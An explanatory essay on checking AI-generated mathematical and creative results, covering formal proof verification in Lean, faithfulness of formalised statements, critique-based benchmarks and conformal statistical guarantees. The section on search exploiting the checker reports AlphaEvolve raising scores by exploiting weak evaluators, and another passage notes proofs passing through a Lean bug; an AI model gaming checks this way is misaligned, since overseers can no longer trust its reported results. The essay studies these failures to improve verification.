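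Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while each of the three outputs has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed Fable 5's counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle on the day it was announced. Accepting the result therefore didn't require trusting Fable 5 or understanding how it found the map. A geometric explanation came later. The map is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and a typical cubic polynomial splits into such a pair in three ways. The counterexample does not cover two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

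### Other problems of this kind

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 problems, mostly unsolved, whose answers a program can check. Some ask for an object that nobody has found, such as a table of numbers with stated properties. Others ask for an object that beats the best published one, such as a denser packing. The rest ask for an exact formula for a number that researchers can so far only approximate. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, each produced three new results.

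For packings and similar problems, the check also shows whether the result is new. An object that beats the best published value cannot already be in the literature, provided the researchers have found the right value to compare it with. No single number can show whether a story or a crystal is new.

The test for exact formulas is weaker. The program accepts a formula if its value matches the known number to as many as 20 digits, which Wang and colleagues say is strong evidence but not proof. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two are identical when rounded to 20 digits.

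### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve automates the search for such objects. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Choose some of the better-scoring programs found so far.
2. Have a language model rewrite parts of them.
3. Run the new programs and score them with the evaluator.
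4. Keep the higher-scoring ones for the next round.

AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for an object, not the object itself. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates with little compute. The system's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve handles files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

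In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most, improved on it in several and fell short on others. The team found it best at combining standard ideas that nobody had had time to try together, and thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

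Their experiments also support the idea that the generator can be unreliable. Runs that used only an expensive language model sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap one. The team attributes this to the cheap model's ideas being more varied, though worse on average, and to the evaluator's ability to discard the bad ones. The cheap model alone beat the published bound on one fairly easy problem for a few dollars, but it failed to find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

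### When the search exploits the checker

The system sometimes raised its score without solving the problem, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a checker that tested a condition at only some points when the problem required it everywhere. Another was an evaluator that relied on answers from a cheap and unreliable language model.

As an example of the first kind of gap, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the checker tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at every tested point and negative everywhere else, so it passes. A search that rewards low values would tend to find functions like this, because breaking the rule between the tested points improves the score.

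The checker can also cover the points between the tested ones if it has a limit L on how steep the function is. No point is more than 1/20 from a tested one, so a function with a value of at least L/20 at every tested point cannot fall below zero in between. The slope of −sin²(10πx) reaches about 31, so the stricter test requires a value of about 1.6 at each tested point and rejects the function, which is zero there. The test is sound, since it never accepts a function that falls below zero, but it is incomplete, since it also rejects some good functions, such as f(x) = x, which is zero at the first tested point.

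Georgiev and colleagues found that the design of the checker strongly affected the results. They needed checkers that did not steer the search towards trivial solutions. When they wanted a construction that worked for all primes, they scored each candidate on many large primes at once, so a trick that suited only one prime scored little better. They also replaced some all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch each other, the search went better when the score depended on the distances between cylinders instead of the number that touched. Cylinders that nearly touch do not solve the problem, however, so such a score can only guide the search, and the final answer still needs an exact check.

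### Results that need a proof

Testing a construction on many primes does not show that it works for all of them. For one such problem in three dimensions, the team gave AlphaEvolve's construction to Deep Think, another AI system, which wrote a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

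The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis depends even more heavily on proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation with a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that, for any fixed δ above zero, takes fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough.

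Testing could not have established OpenAI's claim, which is about how the running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the method tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so the method would show no advantage on any real example, and the proof is the only evidence for the claim. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's result. According to the page that presents it, the text is mainly AI-generated and humans understand "some parts" of it.

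### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof, all in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so an AI system can use any method to find one.

The software around the kernel can still let errors through, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. A file can declare the desired result as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Some commands require trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and the compiler is much larger and has had bugs. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, one command could report success without producing a proof that the kernel had accepted. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2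 depended on that bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checking tool that limits the axioms and commands a proof may use.

Even a perfect kernel establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement means what its author intended, because the intention is expressed in ordinary language, which is not part of the kernel's input.

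### Three versions of one theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the problem with the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 including both ends. Lean accepts all three of these versions as well-formed statements about a function f and a set K of real numbers:

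| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K | There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K | True and faithful |
| B | K is compact, and f is continuous on K | The same as in A | False, because K may be empty |
| C | The same as in A | For every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True but trivial |

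Version B follows the English wording more closely than A, since the sentence omits the condition that the set must be nonempty. Mathematicians take that condition for granted, but the conclusion fails without it because an empty set contains no x.

Version C has the same words as A in a different order. A requires a single x with f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y, while C allows a different x for each y, so x = y always works. The conclusion of C therefore holds even for f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where there is no maximum.

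The two errors have different symptoms. Nobody can prove version B, so a system that tries will keep failing, which may eventually prompt someone to look for the error. Version C has a one-line proof that the kernel will accept. A system that measures quality by successful proof would therefore reject B and reward C. One clue to the error in C is that its proof never uses the assumptions that K is compact and f is continuous.

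### How often statements go wrong

In a pilot study by Mohammad and Sheikh, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis into Lean had changed the meaning.

Repeated review by AI does not always catch false statements. For *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) spent about 500 hours supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as it helped them write 30,000 lines of Lean on the theory of machine learning. Three false statements survived several rounds in which the AI judged its own work. One said that the area under a curve was at most the area of a rectangle, which is true if the curve falls from the rectangle's top left corner but can be false if it rises. In each case, the AI kept reporting that the proof was incomplete and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a person found a counterexample.

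As in version B, the missing proof was a warning of these errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend rechecking the statement when a proof stays incomplete. That can't catch an error like version C, where nothing appears to be wrong.

Published test sets have errors too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a machine could certify the defect. Many problems appear in several variants, so these counts are not error rates. Some defects come from Lean's arithmetic, which gives every operation a value, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. Others come from assumptions that contradict each other, which make a statement provable whatever its conclusion. A few problems were wrong before anyone translated them. Some errors made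 a problem trivial and others made it impossible, so they could raise or lower a system's score.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that the check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that the check "all but guarantees its correctness". OpenAI also published a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

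Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it does not verify the written proof, because the two differ in places. A lemma in the written proof controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. A bound on the effect of pressure also has a different form and derivation in Lean.

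They explain how this happens with a much smaller example, in which they gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A system that revises a proof until Lean accepts it is not required to keep the original argument, and must replace that argument if it is wrong.

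The objection doesn't weaken the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the written lemma with m + 4 derivatives, because the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues examined don't support that version. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, but they don't claim it is wrong.

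They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing can be harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. So no program can faithfully translate every possible text, though this does not prevent an expert from confirming that a particular statement is right.

### Checking the statement

Counterexample search is the remedy that takes the least effort. A program tries particular values, including extreme ones such as zero and the empty set, to see whether the statement fails. This would catch version B immediately but can never catch version C, which is true and so has no counterexamples. A related test for assumptions that contradict each other would also miss C.

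Back-translation can catch errors like C. One model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the original, and another compares the result with the original. A careful back-translation of C would read "for every point there is a point where the function is at least as large", which is obviously not the extreme value theorem. A careless one might read "the function attains its maximum", because that is the familiar theorem with these assumptions. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the back-translation must also be faithful, which is the original problem in reverse. In tests by Mohammad and Sheikh, back-translation caught 59% of altered statements, and a model that compared the original and Lean statements directly caught 63%. Both methods wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful statements.

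Their own method caught 90% with the same rate of false alarms. It generates related statements, some of which should follow from the original, and tests whether the same ones follow from the Lean version. For example, version A directly implies that every continuous function on the numbers from 0 to 1 has an upper limit, but version C does not.

That test has a logical weakness because the statement about upper limits is itself a theorem. A strong enough prover could prove it without using C, and it would then seem to follow from C. The formal definition treats two statements as equivalent if each can be proved from the other, so A and C are equivalent because both are theorems. The method can separate them only because its prover is limited to 30 seconds per attempt, so a stronger prover might do worse.

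The method also passed a false statement. The original statement was that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, then no two elements share an image. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and this made the statement false. For example, adding the two members of a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to 3. Mohammad and Sheikh describe the replacement as a difference of convention. A separate check of the types of object involved did flag it.

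In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) combine several remedies in a system called Theo. When a research paper uses a concept that Lean's library lacks, Theo writes a definition and then tries to prove well-known facts about it. Two models compare each Lean statement with the paper's version, both directly and by back-translation. Another tool restores the Lean statement before the final check, in case the prover has altered it. Theo produced Lean proofs of the main theorems of seven research papers and found a gap in one published proof. For five of the papers, it accepted some earlier results as axioms, so those proofs are reliable only if the earlier results are correct.

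Human experts still reviewed Theo's translations, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that people review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it. Reviewing a statement takes far less work than reading the whole proof. Szeider checked the Lean statement behind OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. He also found that its bound on the running time is weaker than the written theorem's, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Review takes more work when a statement depends on many new definitions, because an error in any of them can change its meaning. Reviewers can also read an unstated assumption into the formal text, as they do with the English version of the extreme value theorem.

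### Accepting what no critic can refute

Many fields have no complete checker. Calculations can screen a proposed crystal, but only a laboratory can show that it can be made, and readers have to judge a story. Still, confirming one error is often easier than confirming that a whole answer is right. A mathematician who cannot vouch for a 50-page proof might still be able to tell whether one step follows from the previous one.

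*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called critique-resilient correctness. After a model answers a question, other models look for flaws. Each objection must come with a witness, which is evidence that someone can check by reading only a short part of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample to a lemma or a test that a program fails. A verifier with a fixed amount of time or effort then upholds the objection, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The answer counts as correct if the verifier upholds no objection that it is wrong or too obscure to check.

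The team tried this on mathematics with eight language models. A panel of models judged each objection, and people decided when the panel disagreed. The team dropped a question if the verifier upheld an objection that the question was faulty. The resulting ranking was stable, agreed well with other measures of ability, and changed little when weaker models replaced the human judges. This is good evidence that the method can rank models, but it does not measure how many accepted answers were wrong.

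That number depends on how different the critics are. Suppose each of seven critics has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. If their chances are independent, all seven will miss it about 8% of the time. If they all have the same blind spots, they will miss it 70% of the time, as often as one critic would alone. Models from different companies often give very similar answers to open-ended requests, so it isn't safe to assume independence. Marro and colleagues state that the standard is relative to the critics, the verifier and the budget, and that surviving criticism is not proof.

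The method also requires each flaw to have a witness, meaning a specific piece of evidence that proves it. For a lighthouse story, a critic could point to the 501st word or to the sentence with the murder, and a parent could confirm either in seconds. No single sentence would prove that the story is dull, and Marro and colleagues exclude subjective judgements of this kind. Novelty suits the method better because a critic can refute a claim of novelty with one book, although confirming it would require a search of all earlier work. The crystal TaCr₂O₆ passed as new until Juelsholt showed that it matched a compound from 1971.

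## What can statistics guarantee about outputs nobody has seen?

A developer can collect verdicts on a sample of lighthouse stories and use them to limit how often other stories go wrong, even though no checker can certify that tonight's story will suit the child who hears it. These statistical guarantees apply after a number of cases that the tester chooses, whereas the theorems on breadth guarantee valid output only "eventually". But the statistical guarantees concern rates over many outputs, and they assume that new outputs arise under the same conditions as the tested ones, which is harder to satisfy when a system searches for novelty.

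### What a clean record proves

Suppose parents read 300 stories from a system and find nothing unsuitable. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it even lower. The parents can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

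Stricter limits require more trials. Showing that fewer than one story in 1,000 is unsuitable takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure among the 300 stories would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The trials must also be independent and match the conditions of use. Three hundred stories for one parent's request are weak evidence about other requests, and the result no longer applies if the developer changes the model or raises its temperature. The rule also fails if the developer tests many versions and publishes only the best result. If 20 versions each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through 300 stories without a failure.

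### Setting a threshold from past verdicts

The rule of three measures a failure rate but does nothing to lower it. Conformal methods use past verdicts to adjust a system until it meets a target. They began in prediction, where a program gives a set of possible answers just large enough to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, extended them to generators. Their framework has three parts:

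- A selection rule takes a request and a series of outputs and decides what to release. It has an adjustable threshold, λ, and higher values make it more cautious.
- An acceptability measure gives a verdict on what the rule releases. It can be a person's opinion, and it needs no reference answer.
- A calibration set holds past requests, with verdicts on everything the rule might have released for them.

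For the lighthouse stories, the system could write ten drafts for each request, from the most adventurous to the tamest, while a program scores each draft for suitability. The rule would release the first draft that scores above λ, or the last draft if none does.

With n calibration cases and a target of γ, the chosen threshold is

λ̂ = the smallest λ at which average acceptability over the n cases is at least (n + 1)γ / n.

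For yes-or-no verdicts, this means at least (n + 1)γ successes. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the rule needs at least 100 × 0.9 = 90 successes. Suppose the rule would have released a suitable story in 84 of the 99 cases at λ = 0.5, 88 at 0.6, 91 at 0.7 and 95 at 0.8. Of these four settings, the developer should choose 0.7, because 0.8 would make the stories tamer than the target requires.

The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the next request as a failure in advance. If 90 of 99 cases succeeded and the next story turns out badly, the count is still 90 in 100. The argument then relies on the 100 cases being exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, so that the new case is no more likely to be one of the failures than any other.

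To complete the proof, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compare λ̂ with the threshold that all 100 cases would have produced. Because λ̂ is at least as cautious, the guarantee also applies to it, as long as extra caution does not reduce acceptability on average. Earlier theory required this to hold in every case. The weaker condition suits stories better, since a tamer draft may occasionally be more upsetting.

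The guarantee holds even if the suitability scores are inaccurate, though poor scores raise the threshold and make the stories duller. The number of cases matters more. A 99% target needs at least 99 cases, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999, even if all of them are successes.

### Guaranteeing that a picture is not a copy

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used this method to guarantee novelty itself. The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 reproduces some of its training pictures almost exactly when given certain prompts. The team used 26 such pictures for calibration and 26 for testing. For each one, a language model started with the prompt that triggered the copy and changed one more token at a time, and the generator made a picture from each version. The selection rule released the first picture that scored above the threshold on a known indicator of memorisation, which depends on how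 strongly the prompt steers the denoising.

Ten people compared each generated picture with the original and called it a copy, a new picture with similar content, or too different. Acceptability was the share of the ten who did not call it a copy. With a target of 0.9, at least nine of the ten, on average, should not call the selected picture a copy. The test results were consistent with the guarantee. People often called the selected pictures new but similar in content, so the rule had not met its target just by choosing unrelated pictures.

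However, the judges compared each picture with only one training picture, so a copy of a different training picture would have passed. The guarantee also counts an unrelated picture as a success. With 26 test pictures, chance alone could shift the average by several percentage points, so the experiment demonstrates the method more than it tests it precisely.

In another experiment, the method set how many attempts an AI agent made at tasks on websites, such as finding a research paper. The agent succeeded about 60% of the time in one attempt. With a limit of ten attempts, the system could guarantee at least one success on more than 65% of tasks while averaging fewer than two attempts, and on nearly 80% when it made more attempts. A language model judged whether the attempts succeeded, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of its judgments. The user still has to work out which attempts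 succeeded.

### Averages and refusals

A system can meet a 90% guarantee and still fail most of the time for one group of users. Suppose nine requests in ten are for eight-year-olds and the system succeeds on 98% of them, but it succeeds on only 18% of the rest, which are for four-year-olds. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, so the system meets its target. Calibrating separately for the younger children would solve the problem, but that requires enough verdicts from their parents.

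The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the true success rate after calibration could easily be 87% or 93%, depending on which cases were in the set. A developer who needs confidence about one system can test it on fresh cases after setting the threshold.

A system can also meet the target by refusing requests. Conf-Gen lets a designer add an option to abstain and count abstaining as acceptable, so some setting always satisfies the formula. A system whose stories are unsuitable half the time could then reach 90% by declining four requests in five, unless the specification also limits refusals.

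### Answers the model never gives

A selection rule can choose only from what the model has produced. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues ran into this limit with trivia questions. An older language model, LLaMA-13B, gave 20 answers to each question, and the rule had to release a list with at least one correct answer. For most target success rates up to 84%, its lists were shorter than those of an earlier conformal method. At 85% and above, the calculated threshold was infinite, and the rule released every distinct answer it had.

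*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the lowest possible error rate. If none of the sampled answers is acceptable for m of the n calibration questions, the limit is m/(n + 1), or 12% for 12 such questions out of 99. The paper's threshold formula also counts the next question as a failure, so the lowest target it can meet in this example is 13%.

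*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) describes the same limit as a ceiling on success. If the model can produce a matching answer for only 40% of questions, no threshold can raise the success rate to 90%. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether a match would appear. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the released sets contained the reference answer 74% of the time on questions the classifier selected, compared with 65% overall. Such a classifier could help users identify in advance which questions the system is likely to miss.

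A system can also use the answers it has sampled so far to estimate the probability that the right answer is not among them. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) call this probability the missing mass in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*. If the missing mass is too high, their system adds the label "Everything Else" to its list to show that the right answer may be one the model has not produced. The label keeps the guarantee true but gives the user no information about what that answer is, so the aim is to use it rarely.

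Noorani and colleagues estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next answer will be new, by applying the Good–Turing estimate to the model's own answers. Suppose a model names the fastest land animal ten times, giving "cheetah" seven times and "lion", "pronghorn" and "ostrich" once each. Three of the ten answers appeared only once, so the estimate is 3/10. More samples reduce the missing mass, but by less each time. With 100 equally likely answers, it falls to 90% after 10 samples and to 37% after 100. They therefore stop sampling when one more answer would make little difference, which leaves more of the budget for other questions.

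The missing-mass estimate concerns what the model might say next, which may not include the correct answer. If a model answers "lion" ten times, its estimated missing mass is zero, even when the correct answer is "cheetah". Azizi makes the same point about relying on unseen mass for individual questions. Noorani and colleagues derive their sampling rule by assuming that the model's answers follow the true distribution, then calibrate on real verdicts so that the final guarantee does not need this assumption.

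The texts of stories nearly always differ, so the estimate is useful only if someone first groups the stories by plot. It then gives the chance that the next story will have a plot the system has not yet used.

### Choosing the tolerance afterwards

Most conformal guarantees also require the user to choose the tolerated error rate, α, before seeing the results. For example, if a proportion α of unacceptable outputs score α or less, a user who accepts anything scoring up to 10% will accept 10% of the unacceptable outputs. But these guarantees don't cover a user who sees that an output scored 0.8% and then says it passed at a tolerance of 1%.

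Stated tolerances mean something different when the user chooses them according to the score. Of every 100 bad outputs, on average one scores 1% or less, and the user accepts it at a tolerance of 1%. Another nine score between 1% and 10%, and the user accepts them at 10%. Dividing each error rate by its reported tolerance and adding the results gives 0.01/0.01 + 0.09/0.10 = 1.9. The total would have been 1 if the user had kept to either tolerance throughout, so errors are nearly twice as common as the reported tolerances imply.

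Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, designed a score that keeps the average of this ratio at or below 1 however the user chooses α. For an output y, the e-score is

s(y) = [f(y) + F] / [(n + 1) f(y)],

where f(y) is any non-negative estimate that tends to be higher for correct outputs. To get F, the system finds the highest estimate it gave to an incorrect output for each of the n calibration requests, then adds these up. Lower scores are better. If n = 99, F = 200 and f(y) = 50, the e-score is 250/5,000, or 5%.

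The score works because the user accepts an output only if s(y) is at most α, so 1/α is at most 1/s(y) for any accepted output. For an incorrect output, 1/s(y) is n + 1 times that output's share of the total f(y) + F. Exchangeable requests have equal shares on average, so this quantity averages at most 1, and so does the ratio of errors to tolerance. The guarantee holds even if f is inaccurate, but a poor estimate gives correct outputs high scores, which makes the method less useful.

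Dhillon and colleagues apply this to mathematical solutions by scoring the first step, then the first two steps together, and so on, so a user can keep the steps before the first mistake. This guarantee is stricter than one for a single tolerance fixed in advance, so a system will usually have to accept fewer outputs to meet it.

### When the search for novelty changes the odds

Exchangeability is hardest to maintain when a system is used to find something better than anything in its data. For example, to find a protein that glows more brightly than known ones, engineers measure the brightness of a few hundred proteins, train a model to predict brightness from the amino acid sequence, and generate new sequences with high predicted brightness. Many of these differ greatly from the measured sequences, and the model's predictions are least reliable there. Its accuracy on the measured sequences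 is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift. The data determine which new sequences the system proposes, but the relationship between a sequence and its brightness stays the same. That makes a correction possible. Each past case x receives the weight

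w(x) = (probability of x under the new system) / (probability of x under the old one).

Suppose the calibration set for a story-writing system has 80 calm stories, of which 2 were unsuitable, and 20 stormy ones, of which 4 were unsuitable, for a failure rate of 6%. The developer then trains the system to write more exciting stories, and now 20% are calm and 80% are stormy. Each calm story in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each stormy one gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted failure rate is (2 × 0.25 + 4 × 4) / (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4) = 16.5%, compared with the 6% a developer would report if they ignored the change.

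The correction requires three things:

- Someone has to know or estimate how often both systems produce each kind of output. Protein engineers often know this, because they create the original sequences by a chosen random process and also choose how to sample the new ones.
- The link between outputs and verdicts must not change. If parents become stricter, the old verdicts no longer apply.
- The old system must have had some chance of producing whatever the new one produces. If the new system starts writing ghost stories and the calibration set has none, no weight can make up for the missing verdicts.

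Using the same data to train and calibrate the model adds a complication, because each measurement then influences which sequences the model proposes. Fannjiang and colleagues account for this by recalculating the weights, treating each measurement in turn as the new one. With plenty of data, it is simpler to keep the calibration cases out of training.

They tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all of which other researchers had already measured. Models trained on 96 to 384 variants proposed new ones, and the method gave a range of plausible brightness for each. The ranges were meant to contain the measured value at least 90% of the time, and they did so between 90% and 92.4% of the time. But when the search was aggressive and there was little training data, many of the ranges covered every brightness in the dataset, so they were correct but gave the engineer no information.

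A larger test used the protein shell of a virus that can carry genes into cells for therapy. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every setting. More than 17% of the designs had an infinite range at the most aggressive setting, but almost none did at moderate settings. An engineer can use such figures to decide how aggressively to search. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) tested three newer methods on the same virus task. Their ranges contained the true value less often than the 90% target without weighting, and at a rate close to or slightly above the target with it.

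### Certifying a batch of molecules

Drug designers rarely know the probabilities that the weights require, so they have to estimate them. *ConfHit* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) uses such estimates to certify, without testing the new molecules, that a generated batch contains at least one hit, meaning a molecule with the desired property. The method compares the batch's highest predicted score with the scores of past molecules that proved inactive. For example, if 4 of 99 inactive molecules score at least as high as a single new one, the probability that an inactive molecule would score that high is at most 5/100, before weighting. If the figure is below the chosen error limit, the method certifies the batch. Otherwise it returns "not confident enough".

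In a test on molecules that should bind to given proteins, with batches of 15 and a 10% error limit, the method cut the certified lists to about four molecules on average. Without the weights, the error rate exceeded the limit for some generators. The test identified hits using a docking program, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds, so the results have not yet been tested in a laboratory. Laghuvarapu and colleagues also warn that the estimated weights can be unreliable when there is little past data.

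The 10% limit means that if a batch contains no hit, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying it. The share of certified batches that contain no hit can be much higher. Suppose 50 of 1,000 batches contain a hit and the method certifies 40 of these. It may also certify up to 10% of the other 950, or 95 batches. Then 95 of the 135 certified batches would contain no hit, even though the method stayed within the limit.

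### Limiting how far a new system may depart

Weights can also help a developer decide how adventurous to let a system become. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with an old system whose failure rate is acceptable and a new one trained to perform better. Their method mixes the two by giving each output a a probability proportional to

min(P_new(a), β × P_old(a)).

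A small β keeps the mixture close to the old system, and a large one brings it close to the new. The program raises β step by step and stops before the weighted failure rate exceeds the tolerance. As in Conf-Gen, it counts the next output as a possible failure, now with the largest weight that any output could have. The storyteller's figures give the following results:

| β | Calm stories | Stormy stories | Weighted failure rate | Counting the next story as a failure |
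|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the old system) | 80% | 20% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 11.3% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 14.2% | 16.9% |
| 4 (the new system) | 20% | 80% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

With a tolerance of 10%, the developer would choose β = 0.5, which allows more stormy stories than before but far fewer than the new system would write. Choosing β from the same verdicts that measure the risk could bias the result, as publishing only the best of 20 tests would. Prinster and colleagues prove that the failure rate is at most the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much replacing one calibration case could change β.

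The method was tested on artificial problems that imitate the search for better biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the problem's rules. Moderate control gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the search wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences. That benefit appeared at tolerances above 60%, which would be far too high for children's stories. The guarantee is again an average, and it assumes that the mix of requests stays stable and that the program can calculate each system's probabilities. The program also uses approximate weights because the exact ones would take too long to compute.

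The formula limits novelty as well as risk. At β = 0.5, no kind of story can appear more than about 1.7 times as often as it did under the old system. A kind that the old system wrote once in a million stories would stay extremely rare, and one that it never wrote could not appear at all. To allow more of these stories under a guarantee, the developer would need somebody to read examples and give verdicts on them before any child hears them.

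## Who sets the limits, and can they be fixed in advance?

Anyone who judges a new kind of story applies a limit that somebody set. For the lighthouse stories, that somebody could be the parent, the company that sells the storytelling app or the company that trained its model. They all have to set their limits before seeing most of the stories, and a system valued for its novelty will probably write something none of them considered. What happens to that story depends on how they expressed the limit.

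### Three ways to draw a limit

The app's developer could list what is forbidden, such as murder, blood and swearing, or what is allowed, such as a dozen approved plots. The developer could also state a principle, such as "nothing that would frighten or endanger an eight-year-old", and have a person or the model itself judge each case.

Suppose the system writes a cheerful story in which the keeper teaches children a secret game of climbing out of a bedroom window at night to signal to ships. The forbidden list doesn't block it because it contains no murder, blood or swearing. The allowed list blocks it because it matches no approved plot, but would also block a gentle story told by a moth that lives in the lamp. A judge applying the principle would reject the first story and accept the second if they saw the danger in the window game, but another judge might consider the game a normal adventure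 for a children's book.

| How the limit is drawn | Verdict on a kind of output nobody imagined | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| List of what is forbidden | Accept | Harmful outputs get through |
| List of what is allowed | Reject | Good outputs never appear |
| Principle | Depends on the judge | Judges disagree |

A list of forbidden outputs permits some outputs outside the acceptance set, while a list of allowed outputs excludes some inside it. Both errors become more likely as the generator's outputs differ more from those the list's author anticipated.

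An allowed list can also be a rule, such as the grammar of a database language. This works because the language's designers decided in advance what counts as a query, which nobody has done for stories.

A prohibition can also cover more than its author intended. A reader of Mowshowitz's AI blog objected to a suggested default that a model should never say anything untrue unless the user has reason to expect it. The reader accepted that "write a story" would be an exception, but thought the default would still make a model less creative and less willing to speculate.

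### A law against one kind of product

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that a European Union ban on these apps began to apply on 2 December. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act.

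This short list of prohibitions doesn't restrict an image generator's landscapes, cartoons or lighthouse illustrations, however strange they are. Lawmakers could set the limit in advance because they could describe the harm, which doesn't depend on how original the picture is.

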